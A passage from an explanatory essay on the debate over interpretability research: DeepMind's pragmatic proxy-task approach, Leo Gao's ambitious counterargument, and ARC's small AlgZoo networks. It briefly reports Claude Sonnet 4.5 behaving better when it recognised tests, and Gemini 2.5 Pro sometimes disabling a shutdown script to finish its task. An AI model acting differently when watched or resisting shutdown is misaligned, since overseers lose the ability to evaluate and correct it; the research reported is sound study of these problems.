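Researchers can also study current models instead of stand-ins. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told Wiblin in September 2025 that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. In December, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely.

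The team now starts with a real problem in making advanced AI safe and chooses a proxy task, something researchers can measure on today's models that should indicate progress on the problem. They then try the simplest methods first. In their main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model often recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that represented this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

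The argument also draws on the team's disappointment with its own work on sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 improving them, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features, but in hindsight could not say how much a given improvement mattered. Practical tests taught the team more. For example, they tested whether a classifier built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better, and it mostly did not.

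In another case, the team didn't need a model's internals to explain its behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* excludes toy models, GPT-2 small and models deliberately trained to misbehave from its recommended starting points. These models are so far from the most advanced ones that a researcher can easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". The team behind the paper would still support such projects if they had an especially convincing purpose and test. It also aims to find out within about two weeks whether a new direction is working. The curve detector study took months,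 so under this rule the researchers would have had to justify continuing several times.

One commenter objected that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the effects of their theories. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers measure progress by task scores, they pursue the scores instead of understanding. The team had partly anticipated this objection, since one of its suggested proxy tasks is to find a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

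The Sonnet example is good evidence that studying current models can solve urgent problems. It is weaker evidence against earlier work on small networks. Subtracting a direction makes sense only if models represent concepts as directions, and researchers had developed that idea partly in smaller networks.

### The case for understanding small systems completely

Leo Gao (2025), who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, replied to the pragmatic turn within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao expects future AI to look very different from current models, and argues that knowing why a safety method works would help researchers predict when it will fail. Gao also argues that ambitious research has ways to measure progress. Every current method scores zero on the strictest existing tests, which leaves plenty of room to improve. Gao's next goal is an interpretable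 model at the level of GPT-1, from which researchers might learn how to build a larger one.

A commenter doubted that anyone can fully understand a model, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. To be sure of any answer, a person would also have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes the answer wrong. Backup heads and negative heads had made the commenter less hopeful about weaker forms of understanding too. Wang's team had described both kinds of head in GPT-2 small, so studying an old model in depth has at least shown people why the problem is hard.

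In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, made the year's clearest defence of small systems. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC thinks ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Large language models can easily do the same tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a large model completely should first be able to understand these small networks.

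ARC also sets a strict standard for an explanation. A researcher must use the structure of the network to estimate how often it is right, instead of running it on many examples and counting. One family of networks reads a list of numbers and reports the position of the second largest. With only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, that is the smaller one. ARC wrote a perfect version of this network by hand, with 10 parameters. Its two scores are:

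score for position 0 = x₁ − x₀

score for position 1 = x₀ − x₁

For 2 and 5, the scores are 3 and −3, so the network correctly chooses the 2. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but for some inputs it multiplies the two numbers by amounts that differ by about one part in 2,048. It therefore makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

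ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, which handles three numbers. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that five of this network's 16 neurons each track the largest number so far or a similar quantity, such as the largest number with one position left out. Most of the other neurons have too many strong connections to separate this way, and ARC could not use its partial account to estimate the network's accuracy well.

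Pragmatic researchers could accept all of this and still disagree about what to do next, because they don't think making AI safer requires complete understanding. For those who do want complete understanding, the 432-parameter network shows how far away it is. ARC has published the network as a challenge, along with five others of the same design trained from different seeds, because an estimate for a single network could be close by chance.
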